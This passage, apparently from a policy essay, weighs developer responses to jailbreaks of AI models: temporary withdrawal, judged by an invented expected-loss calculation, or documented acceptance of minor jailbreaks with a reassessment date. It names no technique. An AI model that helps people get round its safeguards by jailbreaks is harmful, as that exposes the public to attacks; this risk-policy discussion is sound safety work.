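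Withdrawing the model is the only response that works against jailbreaks nobody has yet understood, but it also takes the model away from every honest user. Suppose, with invented figures, that a jailbreak creates a daily chance of one in 10,000 of an attack costing $10 billion. The expected loss is $1 million a day. If withdrawal costs users $5 million a day, it is not worthwhile, but it would be if the daily chance were one in 1,000. The comparison should count only the risk the jailbreak adds to what other models already allow. When the size of the risk is unknown, withdrawing the model for a few days can give time to measure it, provided the developer or government says what finding would end the withdrawal.

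A developer can reasonably accept the risk when the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, or when every available fix would do more harm than the jailbreak. Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks of Fable 5 that get no further than its safety margin. A developer that accepts a jailbreak should record its reasons and the alternatives it compared. It should also set a date to reassess the jailbreak, because the same technique may yield much more from the next model.
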